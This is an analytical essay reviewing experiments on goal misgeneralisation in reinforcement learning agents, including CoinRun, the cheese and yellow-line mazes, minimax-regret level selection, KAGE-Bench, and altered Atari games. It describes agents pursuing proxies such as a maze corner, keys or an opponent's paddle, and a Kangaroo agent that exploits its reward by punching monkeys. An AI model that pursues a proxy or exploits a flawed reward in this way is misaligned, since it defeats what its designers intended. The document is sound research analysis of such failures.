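It is not obvious that the CoinRun agent has a target to detect or choose, as distinct from its movement skill. It could follow the direction "move right" without detecting any object at the end of the level, and it keeps going even when the researchers let it pass through the end wall. The result therefore does not show that goals and skills generally use different visual features. The agent never needed a coin feature, so the experiment cannot show how disturbing a feature it did use for its goal would affect its movement.

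### Training on the levels that separate goal from proxy

Moving a few coins by hand works if the designers have already guessed that the agent might learn to run right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests a way to find the useful levels without knowing the proxy. The researchers call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the intended goal. A maze is never distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner, but it usually is if the cheese is elsewhere.

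The method relies on regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible policy in a given level:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a level and V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π in that level, with later rewards counting slightly less. Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, the shortest path to it takes 20 steps, and each step after the first multiplies the reward by 0.999. The best policy then gets 0.999^19, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets nothing if the cheese is elsewhere, so its regret is 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner and the mouse takes the shortest path, its regret is zero.

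Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing, the corner-seeking mouse falls short of the best average by only about 0.001, and training may never correct such a small shortfall. Minimax regret training instead minimises the average regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for the current policy. For this mouse, that mix contains only distinguishing levels, where its average regret is close to 1.

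The researchers prove a theorem about each approach. Let ε be how far short of the optimum training is allowed to stop, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under ordinary training, if the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than ε, some policy counts as good enough in training even though it pursues the proxy perfectly in the test setting and does badly at the intended goal. This shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is. Under minimax regret, any policy within ε of the optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on every mix of levels in the environment. This is because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix.

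In practice, a second program, called the adversary, chooses the training levels and keeps a store of 4,096. It first samples new levels from the ordinary training mix, lets the agent attempt them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret on each. Levels with high regret replace levels with low regret in the store. The agent then trains with PPO on levels from the store, and the adversary updates its regret estimates. As the agent gets better at a level, its regret there falls and the level tends to drop out of the store.

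This version is called robust prioritised level replay. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also has the adversary make random edits to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keep the variants with high regret. These edits can turn a single maze with misplaced cheese into many. In the main experiments, the researchers did not let the edits turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

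The adversary also has to estimate how much reward the best policy would earn. One method uses the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in that level. The other, which the researchers call an oracle, calculates the true value from the shortest paths, which is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

They compared these methods with ordinary training in three kinds of 13×13 maze, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the total. The third kind of maze is based on another experiment by Koch and colleagues, in which an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

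| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels needed for correct generalisation evidently varies. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, while in the corner maze every minimax-regret method generalised correctly with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with the oracle succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero. In the dish maze, ordinary training with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually improved when extended beyond 200 million steps, but with lower shares even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

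Regret is also a better criterion for choosing levels than low reward. When the adversary looked for levels where the agent earned least, about 80% of the levels it stored in most runs of the corner maze had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agents learned almost nothing. These impossible levels have zero regret because even the best policy earns nothing on them.

### Did the failing agents still pursue the proxy?

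To check whether the low scorers could still navigate, the researchers also scored every agent on the proxy goal, which they never rewarded in training. In the corner and dish mazes, all agents did well on levels where the two goals agreed. On the distinguishing levels, the agents that scored low on reaching the cheese scored high on reaching the corner or the dish. In the keys maze, where the proxy is harder to define, the researchers counted how many keys an agent was carrying, since there were never more than three chests to open.

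This is good evidence of goal misgeneralisation overall, but the scores are averages, so they are weaker evidence about individual mazes. When the researchers kept one maze fixed and tried 122 positions for the cheese, they found isolated positions where an otherwise successful agent failed to reach it. An agent that misses the cheese at one of these positions might be going to the corner, or it might be stuck.

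### Limits of minimax regret

The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary and covers only levels that the adversary can produce. None of the methods had distinguishing levels to amplify when the training mix contained none and edits could not create any. With unrestricted edits, ACCEL succeeded even when it started from such a mix. The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level, because some regret is unavoidable and the adversary may concentrate on levels where no policy could do much better.

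Poor estimates of regret can make the problem worse. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, an agent that gathers keys rarely opens the chests quickly by chance, so its best recorded score stays low and its regret is underestimated. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training in the keys maze. The regret-based methods also took nearly twice as long to run, because the agent has to attempt many levels only so the adversary can score them.

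These agents received a separate grid of zeros and ones for each kind of object rather than an image, so detecting the target was much easier than in CoinRun. In the dish maze, the researchers repeated the dish's position in six grids and gave the cheese only one, to make the proxy more attractive. When each had one grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust. The results are therefore mostly about which target an agent pursues, and agents trained on images could also fail to detect the target, which these mazes don't test.

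### When the new levels give no reward

Minimax regret needs a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels. Two earlier methods tried to manage without one.

Nait El Barj and Sautory used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to supervise the maze agent. They trained the agent with the cheese near the top right corner, paused, and asked GPT-4 how the training might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. They then let the agent try mazes with the cheese in random places, asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of attempts, and trained a reward model on its choices. Finally, they resumed training the agent in the original mazes with the new reward.

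This improved generalisation for seven of the ten region sizes, most at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, so a better reward could only encourage the same behaviour.

Armstrong and colleagues instead tried to infer several possible rewards and choose between them. Their agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. An algorithm called ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which were in effect "get to the right-hand end" and "get the coin". One version of the agent pursued the average of the two and collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels. For another version, a person picked the right hypothesis after looking at an image typical of each. After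 100,000 more training steps on that hypothesis, this agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

Armstrong and colleagues presented this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but that claim seems too strong. The better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and they do not report how many of those misses were deaths. The person's choice is also new information about the reward, even if only a single bit. ACE is the proprietary algorithm of their company, Aligned AI, so the crucial step is hard for others to examine.

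One of their examples complicates the division between goal and skill. In a level with monsters near the coin, the standard agent stayed on the left and made no progress, which looks like a failure of capability. The agent that had learned to pursue the coin jumped straight to it, because collecting the coin ends the level before the monsters can reach the agent. The monsters were a serious obstacle only if the agent's goal was to get past them.

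## When the target changes colour

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the target looked the same in training and testing but changed position. In the yellow-line maze, the target's appearance changed in testing instead. The line's position varied across the training mazes, so position could not become a proxy for the target.

### The gem and the red line

The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line went to a yellow gem rather than a red line in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. In the 2021 version of the experiment, the mouse trained on a yellow gem almost always went to a yellow star rather than a red gem. Colour seemed to matter more than shape with both pairs of objects.

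Shrinking the image for the agent erased about half of the lines and a fifth of the gems. In a 25×25 maze, each square is two or three pixels wide after shrinking, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the remaining objects were one to four coloured pixels. A target that small has a colour but hardly any shape, so in many training mazes the mouse could only have used colour.

The vanishing lines do not fully explain the preference for the gem. If the red line was invisible in half of the trials and the mouse went to the gem in all of those, it must still have chosen the gem in 78% of the trials where the line was visible to reach 89% overall. Training with invisible targets could also have taught the mouse a way of searching, such as following the left-hand wall, which would make it harder to tell from its path what it was pursuing. Two smaller flaws were that the gem and the training line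 were slightly different yellows and that the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

### A hundred agents in a smaller maze

In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simpler 5×5 maze, every object stays visible to the agent unless its colour matches the background. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, with each of the three colour grids at either 0 or 255. They also removed dead ends, so one object could never block the only route to the other. In tests, reaching either object ends the episode. Training an agent in this maze takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

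The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

Their plots show each agent as a dot, with its preference on one axis and its mean episode length on the other. A trained agent normally takes about 4 steps per episode, while random movement takes about 96. A preference of 80% counts as full, because agents step on the other object by accident about 20% of the time.

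The two axes are linked. A mouse that wanders at random reaches each object first about half the time, so losing competence also pulls its preference score towards 50%. A score of 50% is good evidence of indifference only if the episodes are short.

A long mean episode does not always indicate random movement either. If episodes still end after 500 steps, as in the original maze, a mouse that finishes in 4 steps in 81% of levels and gets stuck in the other 19% will average about 98 steps, almost the same as a mouse that moves randomly. Such agents were rare, but a reader cannot rule out that a particular dot represents one.

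### Red, green and blue lines

With a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but still reached an object quickly.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again. Most were still competent, but many now went to the line while others still went to the gem. Someone who saw only this test might conclude that many of the agents had learned to pursue lines, while someone who saw only the red-line test would conclude that nearly all had learned to pursue yellow. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, but some became less competent.

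This is puzzling if the agents perceive colour as people do, because the red and green lines have the same shape and neither is yellow. But in the three grids that the network receives, a red line matches yellow in the red grid and a green line matches it in the green grid. A blue line has 0 wherever yellow has 255, and 255 wherever yellow has 0.

An agent can solve the training mazes using any grid in which the line stands out, and the reward does not favour one such grid over another. Yellow stands out against a black floor only in the red and green grids. The table shows which objects an agent could detect on that floor if it relied on only one of them.

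| Objects in the maze | Agent using only the red grid | Agent using only the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Blue line and yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

This explains much of the agents' behaviour. An agent that uses the green grid goes to the gem when the line is red, because the red line doesn't appear in that grid. When the line is green, the agent may go to the line instead. The agents that stayed competent but had no preference between the red line and the gem may have used the red grid, where both objects are equally bright, and paid little attention to shape. The blue line appears in neither grid, so neither kind of agent should prefer it to the gem.

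On its own, this explanation predicts that agents should choose a red line over the gem about as often as a green one, but in the first experiment they did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the floor and wall textures caused the difference, because their colours are unevenly spread across the three grids. If the textures made the yellow line easier to pick out in the green grid, for example, most agents would learn to rely on green and ignore a red line. To test this, they trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, as the texture explanation predicts.

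The original finding therefore depended partly on testing with a red line. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several random seeds. If they had used a green line, they might have found that some seeds produced agents that chose by colour and others produced agents that seemed to choose by shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralisation happens mainly through colour, and that an apparent preference for shape comes from the arbitrary choice of grid. I think this is slightly too strong. The choice of grid explains why some agents could detect the green line, but not why they went to it when the gem was just as bright in the same grid. The two objects then differ only in shape (and the number of pixels they cover), so these agents probably used shape as well. On this reading, colour determines which objects are candidates and shape helps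 the agent choose among them.

The simple maze may also exaggerate the role of single grids, because photographs seldom contain such pure colours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape. Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighed colour in their mazes.

### How well the grids predict preferences

If this explanation is right, an agent's preference between a red line and a green line should predict its preference between a red line and the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid should prefer both the green line and the gem to the red line, because the red line is missing from that grid. An agent that relies on the red grid should prefer the red line to the green one, and should have a weaker preference for the gem over the red line or none at all.

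Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. The researchers then used linear regression to predict each agent's preference for the gem over the red line from its preference for the green line over the red line. The green-line preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

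This supports the explanation, but less strongly than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected. Measurement noise does not explain the other 44%, because with 1,000 levels per test the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of that 44% could come from fitting a straight line to a relationship that levels off, as it would if agents cluster near 20% and 80%. The rest presumably comes from differences between agents other than their choice of grid.

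Agent-8894, named after its random seed, is the clearest exception. It preferred the red line to the gem, although its preference for the green line over the red one implied the opposite. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it learned to detect the shape, and that its preference for green is weaker than its preference for lines. It must also have been able to detect a line in the red grid.

The explanation fits less well for another 100 agents, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one grid, so the agents had no grids to choose between, and the researchers expected no misgeneralisation. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem. In the red grid the two objects differ only in shape, so an agent that ignored shape should have been indifferent between them. The researchers say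 they cannot explain the split.

In another of their tests, the same agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one. Some preferred the red line more than 80% of the time, which is above the score for a full preference, so they must have stepped on the other line less often than they would have by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents were avoiding the other line, perhaps because it looked like a wall. If so, the yellow line may have looked like a target in the red grid and an obstacle in the green one. Agents that reacted strongly to the obstacle would go to the red gem, which doesn't appear in the green grid. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

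### Rare agents among 512

A white line is 255 in all three colour grids, so an agent has more ways to solve the same task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, changing only the random seed, and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. They then searched the results for unusual agents.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly competent. An agent that relied only on the blue grid would do this, because the yellow line does not appear there. But if every agent had picked one of the three grids at random, about 170 would have relied on blue. Some of those might have ignored the gem because of its shape and wandered, but probably more than one would have behaved like Agent-439.

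Two other agents, 56 and 3824, were unusual in not preferring the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue grid. Most agents presumably use the blue grid at least a little, but few can rely on it alone, or more would have behaved like Agent-439. The typical agent in this experiment therefore seems to combine information from several grids, which may also help explain why the earlier regression was only moderately successful.

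Even agents that combine grids may do so differently. Neither Agent-2505 nor Agent-9986 had a colour preference, but Agent-2505 was highly competent in every test, while Agent-9986 was much less competent when the objects were pure red, green or blue. Agent-9986 may have needed a signal in more than one grid before it treated something as a target. The same seems to be true of Agent-2875, which strongly preferred purple lines but did worse than chance with pure colours.

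With this many agents and tests, some odd results will be due to chance. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but each preference was so close to 50% that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed the cycle to chance. Agent-439's strong preference over 1,000 levels cannot be this kind of noise. It is much less certain how often such agents occur, because one case in 512 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

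A team that trains one agent, or ten, will probably never see an agent like this. The team also cannot assume that an explanation of one agent's behaviour will hold after retraining with another seed, even if both agents do equally well in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek raise the same concern about the largest AI models, which are too expensive to train hundreds of times.

### Lost competence or a missing target

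In the plots, long episodes count as a loss of capability. This is partly right, because a mouse that takes 90 steps to cross a 5×5 maze isn't pursuing any goal competently. But its movement skill might still be intact. Suppose a mouse relies on the green grid and is placed in a maze with a black floor, a red line and a blue line. The green grid contains no line, so the mouse has nothing to walk towards and might wander or get stuck. This is an interpretation of the results that Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not test.

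Such a mouse would have had little reason to learn to search. In the original mazes the line was often invisible, so training rewarded any method that found it anyway. In the simplified mazes the training target was always visible, so an agent could earn full reward without learning what to do in an empty maze. Its poor performance there would then be due to never having learned the skill rather than having lost it.

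The published results make a general loss of movement skill unlikely. The same agents did well on the same 1,000 levels with some pairs of colours and badly with others, so the mazes were not too hard for them. Agent-1278, for example, was trained on white lines and very strongly preferred blue ones. It broke down when offered a red line and a green line, neither of which appears in the blue grid. Agent-410 preferred blue just as strongly but did not break down in the same test, presumably because it could use another grid when the blue one was empty.

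Other results do not fit the simplest version of this interpretation, in which the target is invisible. Some agents lost competence with the blue line even though the maze also contained the yellow gem, which appears in the red and green grids exactly as brightly as the training target. If these agents had no target, they must have rejected the gem, perhaps because they had learned to look for a line in a particular grid. That is possible, but it would mean that shape matters a good deal to agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe mainly in terms of colour.

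The results on grey backgrounds are harder to explain by an invisible target. On mid-grey, a pure colour is either brighter or darker than the floor in every grid, so no line ever disappears, yet Ramanauskas and Şimşek found much more loss of competence there than on black. Red and yellow lines are both bright in the red grid, but in the green grid a red line is dark and a yellow one is bright. A filter that learned to respond to bright streaks might not respond to dark ones, so the policy would still miss the target. Alternatively, the unfamiliar dark streak might interfere with how the network detects walls or picks moves. Episode lengths are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

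When the agents trained on yellow lines with black backgrounds chose between a red line and a green line, those that preferred green stayed competent. Those that preferred red lost some of their competence, even though their preferred line was in the maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse might be responsible. For instance, if the walls were brighter in the red grid than in the green, an agent might have learned to use the green grid to tell a line from a wall, which it could not do with a pure red line.

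Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when it faced two white lines. It had trained on white lines, so neither an unfamiliar colour nor a missing target can explain this. Perhaps it could not settle on one line. An agent without memory could step towards one line, slightly favour the other from its new position, and step back. In that case it could still detect targets and move competently, but its target choice would be at fault.

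### Putting the yellow line back

If a mouse wanders in a maze with a blue line and a yellow gem, researchers could test why by replacing only the gem with the familiar target, a yellow line, in the same maze. If the mouse then walks straight to the yellow line, it can navigate that maze even with a blue line present, so its earlier failure had to do with the target. If it still gets stuck, the blue line may be interfering with its movement.

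In an even stronger version of this test, the researchers could pause the episode once the mouse is stuck in a corner, add a yellow line and continue. These agents have no memory, so the steps already spent in the corner would not affect the mouse's next move. If the mouse immediately walked out, that would show it had been able to leave all along.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran part of this control. They took the agents trained on black backgrounds and tested them with a yellow line and a black gem. The gem is invisible on black, so the agents could see only the familiar target. This measures how well each agent navigates when it has something to pursue. But the test also removes the unfamiliar line, so it cannot show whether that line was getting in the way. Their plots also do not link each agent's results across tests, so a reader cannot check whether the agents that failed with the blue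 line did well with the yellow one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested the agents with no visible objects, which directly measures how an agent behaves without a target. Some agents reached an invisible object in 38 steps on average, far fewer than the 96 for random movement. These agents have a useful way of searching even though their training never required one. The researchers wonder what algorithm they might be using.

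Researchers would also need to compare each agent's step count in a maze with a red line and a blue line with its own count in an empty maze, because a mean of 90 steps in an empty maze could be normal for one agent and unusually bad for another. If an agent takes about 38 steps in both mazes, it is probably treating the maze with lines as empty. If it takes 38 steps in the empty maze and 90 with the lines, something about the lines is making it worse than it would be with no target. It would also help to count the episodes in which an agent reaches neither object, as Brown and Young do.

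A more recent experiment with a different kind of agent includes much of this control. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object, such as a bed, in simulated houses. They tested the same trained networks from the same 25 starting positions before and after replacing the object with a different-looking one of the same type. In the four houses where they could make this replacement, the success rate of agents trained with PPO directly from images fell from 0.94 to 0.58. These agents could evidently get through the houses from those positions when the original object was there. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the agents had tied their recognition of the goal to one version of the object.

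The replacement could change the object's shape as well as its colours, and it moved the object's nearest surface by up to 0.49 metres. This movement does not explain the failures, because in the house where the surface moved furthest, agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings still succeeded 99% of the time, while the PPO agents' success rate fell from 94% to 33%.

The object also stayed in one place in each house throughout training, so an agent that had memorised the route should have succeeded after the change. The PPO agents must have been using the object's appearance, either to recognise it as the target or as a landmark. The success rates do not show which, or whether the failing agents wandered, got stuck or walked competently to something else.

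## When the scene changes and the task does not

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues paired the CoinRun agent that runs past its coin with an example of capability failure. For this example, they kept the same game but changed the contrast of the images the agent received. The example isolates lost skill well if the coin stays at the right-hand end. An agent that pursues the coin and one that merely runs right must then do the same thing, so neither goal can explain why an agent falls into the lava.

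A change in contrast can make the network miss an obstacle. Suppose a filter measures the difference in brightness at the edge of a pit, and later layers react only to differences above 50 units. If the difference is 80 units in training, halving the contrast reduces it to 40, and the later layers no longer react to the pit.

In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) measured losses of this kind using a platform game they built. Their program can change one property of the picture, such as the background or the lighting, without changing the physics or the reward. The agent earns reward for covering new ground and loses some for jumping, standing still and using up time. It succeeds if it covers 490 units before time runs out, and a perfect run covers about 500. The researchers trained ten agents with PPO for each of 34 pairs of training and test pictures.

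A change of contrast cut the success rate by 91.5% but the distance covered by only 18%. Across all nine picture filters, which also included changes of brightness, hue and noise, success fell from 0.83 to 0.11, while the average distance fell from 431 to 381. The agents could still run and clear many obstacles. Success is a strict measure here, because an agent that loses slightly more than 2% of a perfect run fails the level. However, the researchers recorded each agent's best result from any point in training, which makes the agents look better.

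They also prove a result about how a change in the picture turns into a change in play. Let s be the true situation in the game, o the image, a the action and ξ the visual settings. For an agent without memory,

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s)

where O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that the game draws situation s as image o. The agent's score under the new settings is exactly the score that the policy π_ξ would earn in the original game. For example, an agent at the edge of a pit might jump with probability 0.95 when the background is black and 0.05 when it is purple. Its weights are the same in both cases, but in effect a worse player has taken over. The result covers changed goals as well as lost skills, because π_ξ could also be a competent player that pursues something else. To tell which has happened, researchers have to find out how the actions went wrong.

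### Losing the ball

The simplest way to lose a skill is to stop detecting something the skill depends on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play, then tested agents that had trained only on the originals. The table covers agents trained with PPO, DQN and IMPALA. DQN estimates the value of each action and has no separate actor, while IMPALA is an actor-critic method built for training on many machines at once. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

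| Game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, original | 123 | 391 | 303 |
| Breakout, red blocks | 144 | 413 | 247 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Boxing, original | 92 | 99 | 94 |
| Boxing, agent's boxer red | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| River Raid, original | 14,030 | 16,186 | 17,421 |
| River Raid, new colours | 439 | 368 | 721 |

In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks. The PPO agent did as well as before when the blocks turned red, so an unfamiliar colour somewhere on the screen is not enough to ruin its play. When the paddle and ball turned red, its score fell by 99%.

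The PPO agents received greyscale images, so they saw the new colours only as changes in brightness. The usual conversion gives pure white a brightness of 255 and pure red about 76. In Boxing, the agent's boxer is normally white and its opponent black. If the agent's boxer is changed to red, it appears dark grey, and the network may fail to detect it or may react to it as it would to the opponent.

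Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that received a map of where the objects were instead of the picture. One scored 259 in ordinary Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball. The recoloured game is therefore no harder for an agent that has the objects' positions. But this agent was a separately trained network, so its success doesn't prove that the agent trained on pictures still had the skill to bounce the ball.

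An older experiment comes closer to proving that an agent can keep its skill when the scene changes. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) added visual clutter to Breakout, such as green lines or a rectangle, and their trained agent then scored 3 or less. They next trained a generative adversarial network to redraw each altered frame in the style of the original game. This method trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. With the redrawn frames, the agent played perfectly, even though the redrawing sometimes added or removed blocks. The agent had kept its skill at Breakout but could use it only on images that looked like the original game.

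### Too many circles

A feature can also respond to something irrelevant. In one test by Cherepanov and colleagues, the agent controlled a teal circle, and the researchers added seven identical circles that had no effect on the game. The agent's success rate fell by 92.0%, while the distance it covered fell by 12.8%. Adding indigo circles instead reduced success by 42.4%. Success kept falling as the number of identical shapes rose from zero to eleven.

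A likely explanation is that the agent has to locate its own circle on the screen to time its jumps. A filter that responds to teal circles now responds in eight places instead of one, and later layers cannot reliably pick out the right response. Resemblance alone does not always reduce success much. An agent whose character was a skeleton lost only 1.4% of its success when the researchers added other skeletons, but it lost 31.4% with a version labeled "sticky" in the benchmark.

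In the maze, a yellow gem activated a feature that the mouse had used to find its target, and the mouse went competently to the gem. Here, copies of the agent's own character seem to activate a feature that the agent used to find itself, and its jumps went wrong. The same kind of error in the network can therefore produce a changed goal or a lost skill, depending on what the agent used the feature for.

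### Scoreboards, clouds and mountains

Some agents rely on parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the task but happened to track progress in training. Song, Jiang and colleagues (*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) found this in the platform game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earned reward for moving right. They trained it on 47 levels and tested it on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard, the timer, clouds and background textures. The clouds slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards, so their position indicates how far he has come.

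The researchers trained one agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. An agent can do this in a fixed level by learning which buttons to press at which time, without detecting obstacles. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on the test levels rose 8% for one network design (from 1,052 to 1,141) and 11% for another (from 1,130 to 1,250). The standard deviation between training runs was about 40 reward. The agents still did far worse on new levels than in training. The new levels also had new layouts, so unfamiliar scenery can explain only part of the gap.

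Song and colleagues use a simple linear model to describe this reliance. Each image has one part that means the same in every level, such as the position of a monster, and another that depends on the particular level, such as the position of a cloud. In a single level, either part can be enough to work out the right action:

action = α × (estimate from the stable part) + (1 − α) × (estimate from the scenery)

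In the training level, every value of α gives the same action, because the estimates from the stable part and the scenery are both right. Suppose the correct push on a joystick is 10 and α, the weight on the stable part, is 0.6. The stable part then contributes 6 and the scenery 4. In a new level, the scenery may give an estimate of −5 instead of 10, and the push drops to 4. An agent with α = 1 would still push by 10, but both agents would have earned the same reward in training.

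Removing scenery can do similar damage. When Blüml and colleagues removed the mountains from StarGunner, a shooting game, the score of i-DQN, a newer variant of DQN, fell from 55,411 to 9,726. IMPALA scored about the same with and without them (166,881 and 171,169). PPO's average fell by almost half, but its results varied so much that the uncertainty ranges overlap. i-DQN evidently relied on the mountains, though the scores do not show how it used them.

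### Stuck at the same obstacle

A single error may do little harm if the agent gets another chance, but an agent without memory tends to repeat a failed move while the picture stays the same. If it jumps at an obstacle with probability p at each step, it will take 1/p steps on average to jump. This is about one step at p = 0.95 but 100 steps at p = 0.01, which could use up much of a timed episode. Giving the agent the last four frames, as is common in Atari, does not help much once all four are the same.

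Cherepanov and colleagues' agents chose each action from a single frame, and their results fit this pattern. When agents trained on a black background faced a purple one, their success rate fell by 92.2% and the distance they covered fell by 59.6%, much more than it did under the filters. Their total reward fell by 1,591. The reward deducts points for both standing still and jumping, so needless jumps could explain some of that loss. Counting repeated moves would show how often the agents got stuck, as Langosco and colleagues' mice occasionally did in the corners of their mazes.

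Trained agents shown an unfamiliar picture completed the level less often than a policy that ignored the picture and always pressed right and jump together. In Cherepanov and colleagues' episodes, that policy succeeded 59% of the time, while trained agents under the filters averaged 11%. The fixed policy could not hesitate at an obstacle, although its constant jumping reduced its total reward to about −5,000.

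### How people coped with the same changes

A drop in an agent's score could mean that the altered game is harder. To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one Atari game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version. The study covered fifteen games, including Boxing with a red boxer and Breakout with a red paddle and ball. People's scores rose in thirteen games and fell in two. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed, their scores fell notably, but less than the agents' scores.

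Part of the rise may come from practice, since everyone played the altered version last. But practice cannot explain why the agents lost nearly all their points after a change that people handled easily.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents pick the right actions for the wrong reasons. This seems too strong for the recoloured games. Using brightness to find a ball is a sensible method that fails when the brightness changes, and it involves no mistake about the purpose of the game. Many of their other changes affect the rules as well as the scene, and these scores can have different causes. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more reward. When Blüml and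 colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The main fault there is in the reward, which was never higher for climbing than for punching.

### The Pong agent and its opponent's paddle

Pong is harder to classify. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each side scores when the other misses. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so in training its height and the ball's are more than 99% correlated.

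Delfosse and colleagues noticed the consequences because they had built agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions, and their final policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. One tree chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest the ball was a less reliable guide because it flickers on the screen. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both these agents and ordinary agents trained on images dropped to the level of random play.

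*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a custom version of Pong with two computer opponents, one that always tracks the ball and one that tracks it only when the ball is approaching. An agent trained against the second opponent did surprisingly badly, never scoring above 15 points in 10,000 rounds of training. This suggested that agents facing the first opponent were using its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

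Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure goal misalignment, and there is a good case for that. The intended goal is to return the ball, and "stay level with the opponent" would be a proxy for it, like the corner in the cheese mazes. Blüml and colleagues separated the two without hiding anything, by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The PPO agent went from winning by about 18 points to losing by about 15, as one would expect if it lined up with the motionless paddle and missed the ball.

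The agent may have used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, much as a driver in fog follows another car's tail lights without trying to reach them. If so, this was a capability failure: the agent's target never changed, but it could no longer detect it reliably. With an invisible opponent, the agent played at random. This supports the capability reading, or at least does not support a changed goal, because an agent that plays at random is not competently pursuing anything.

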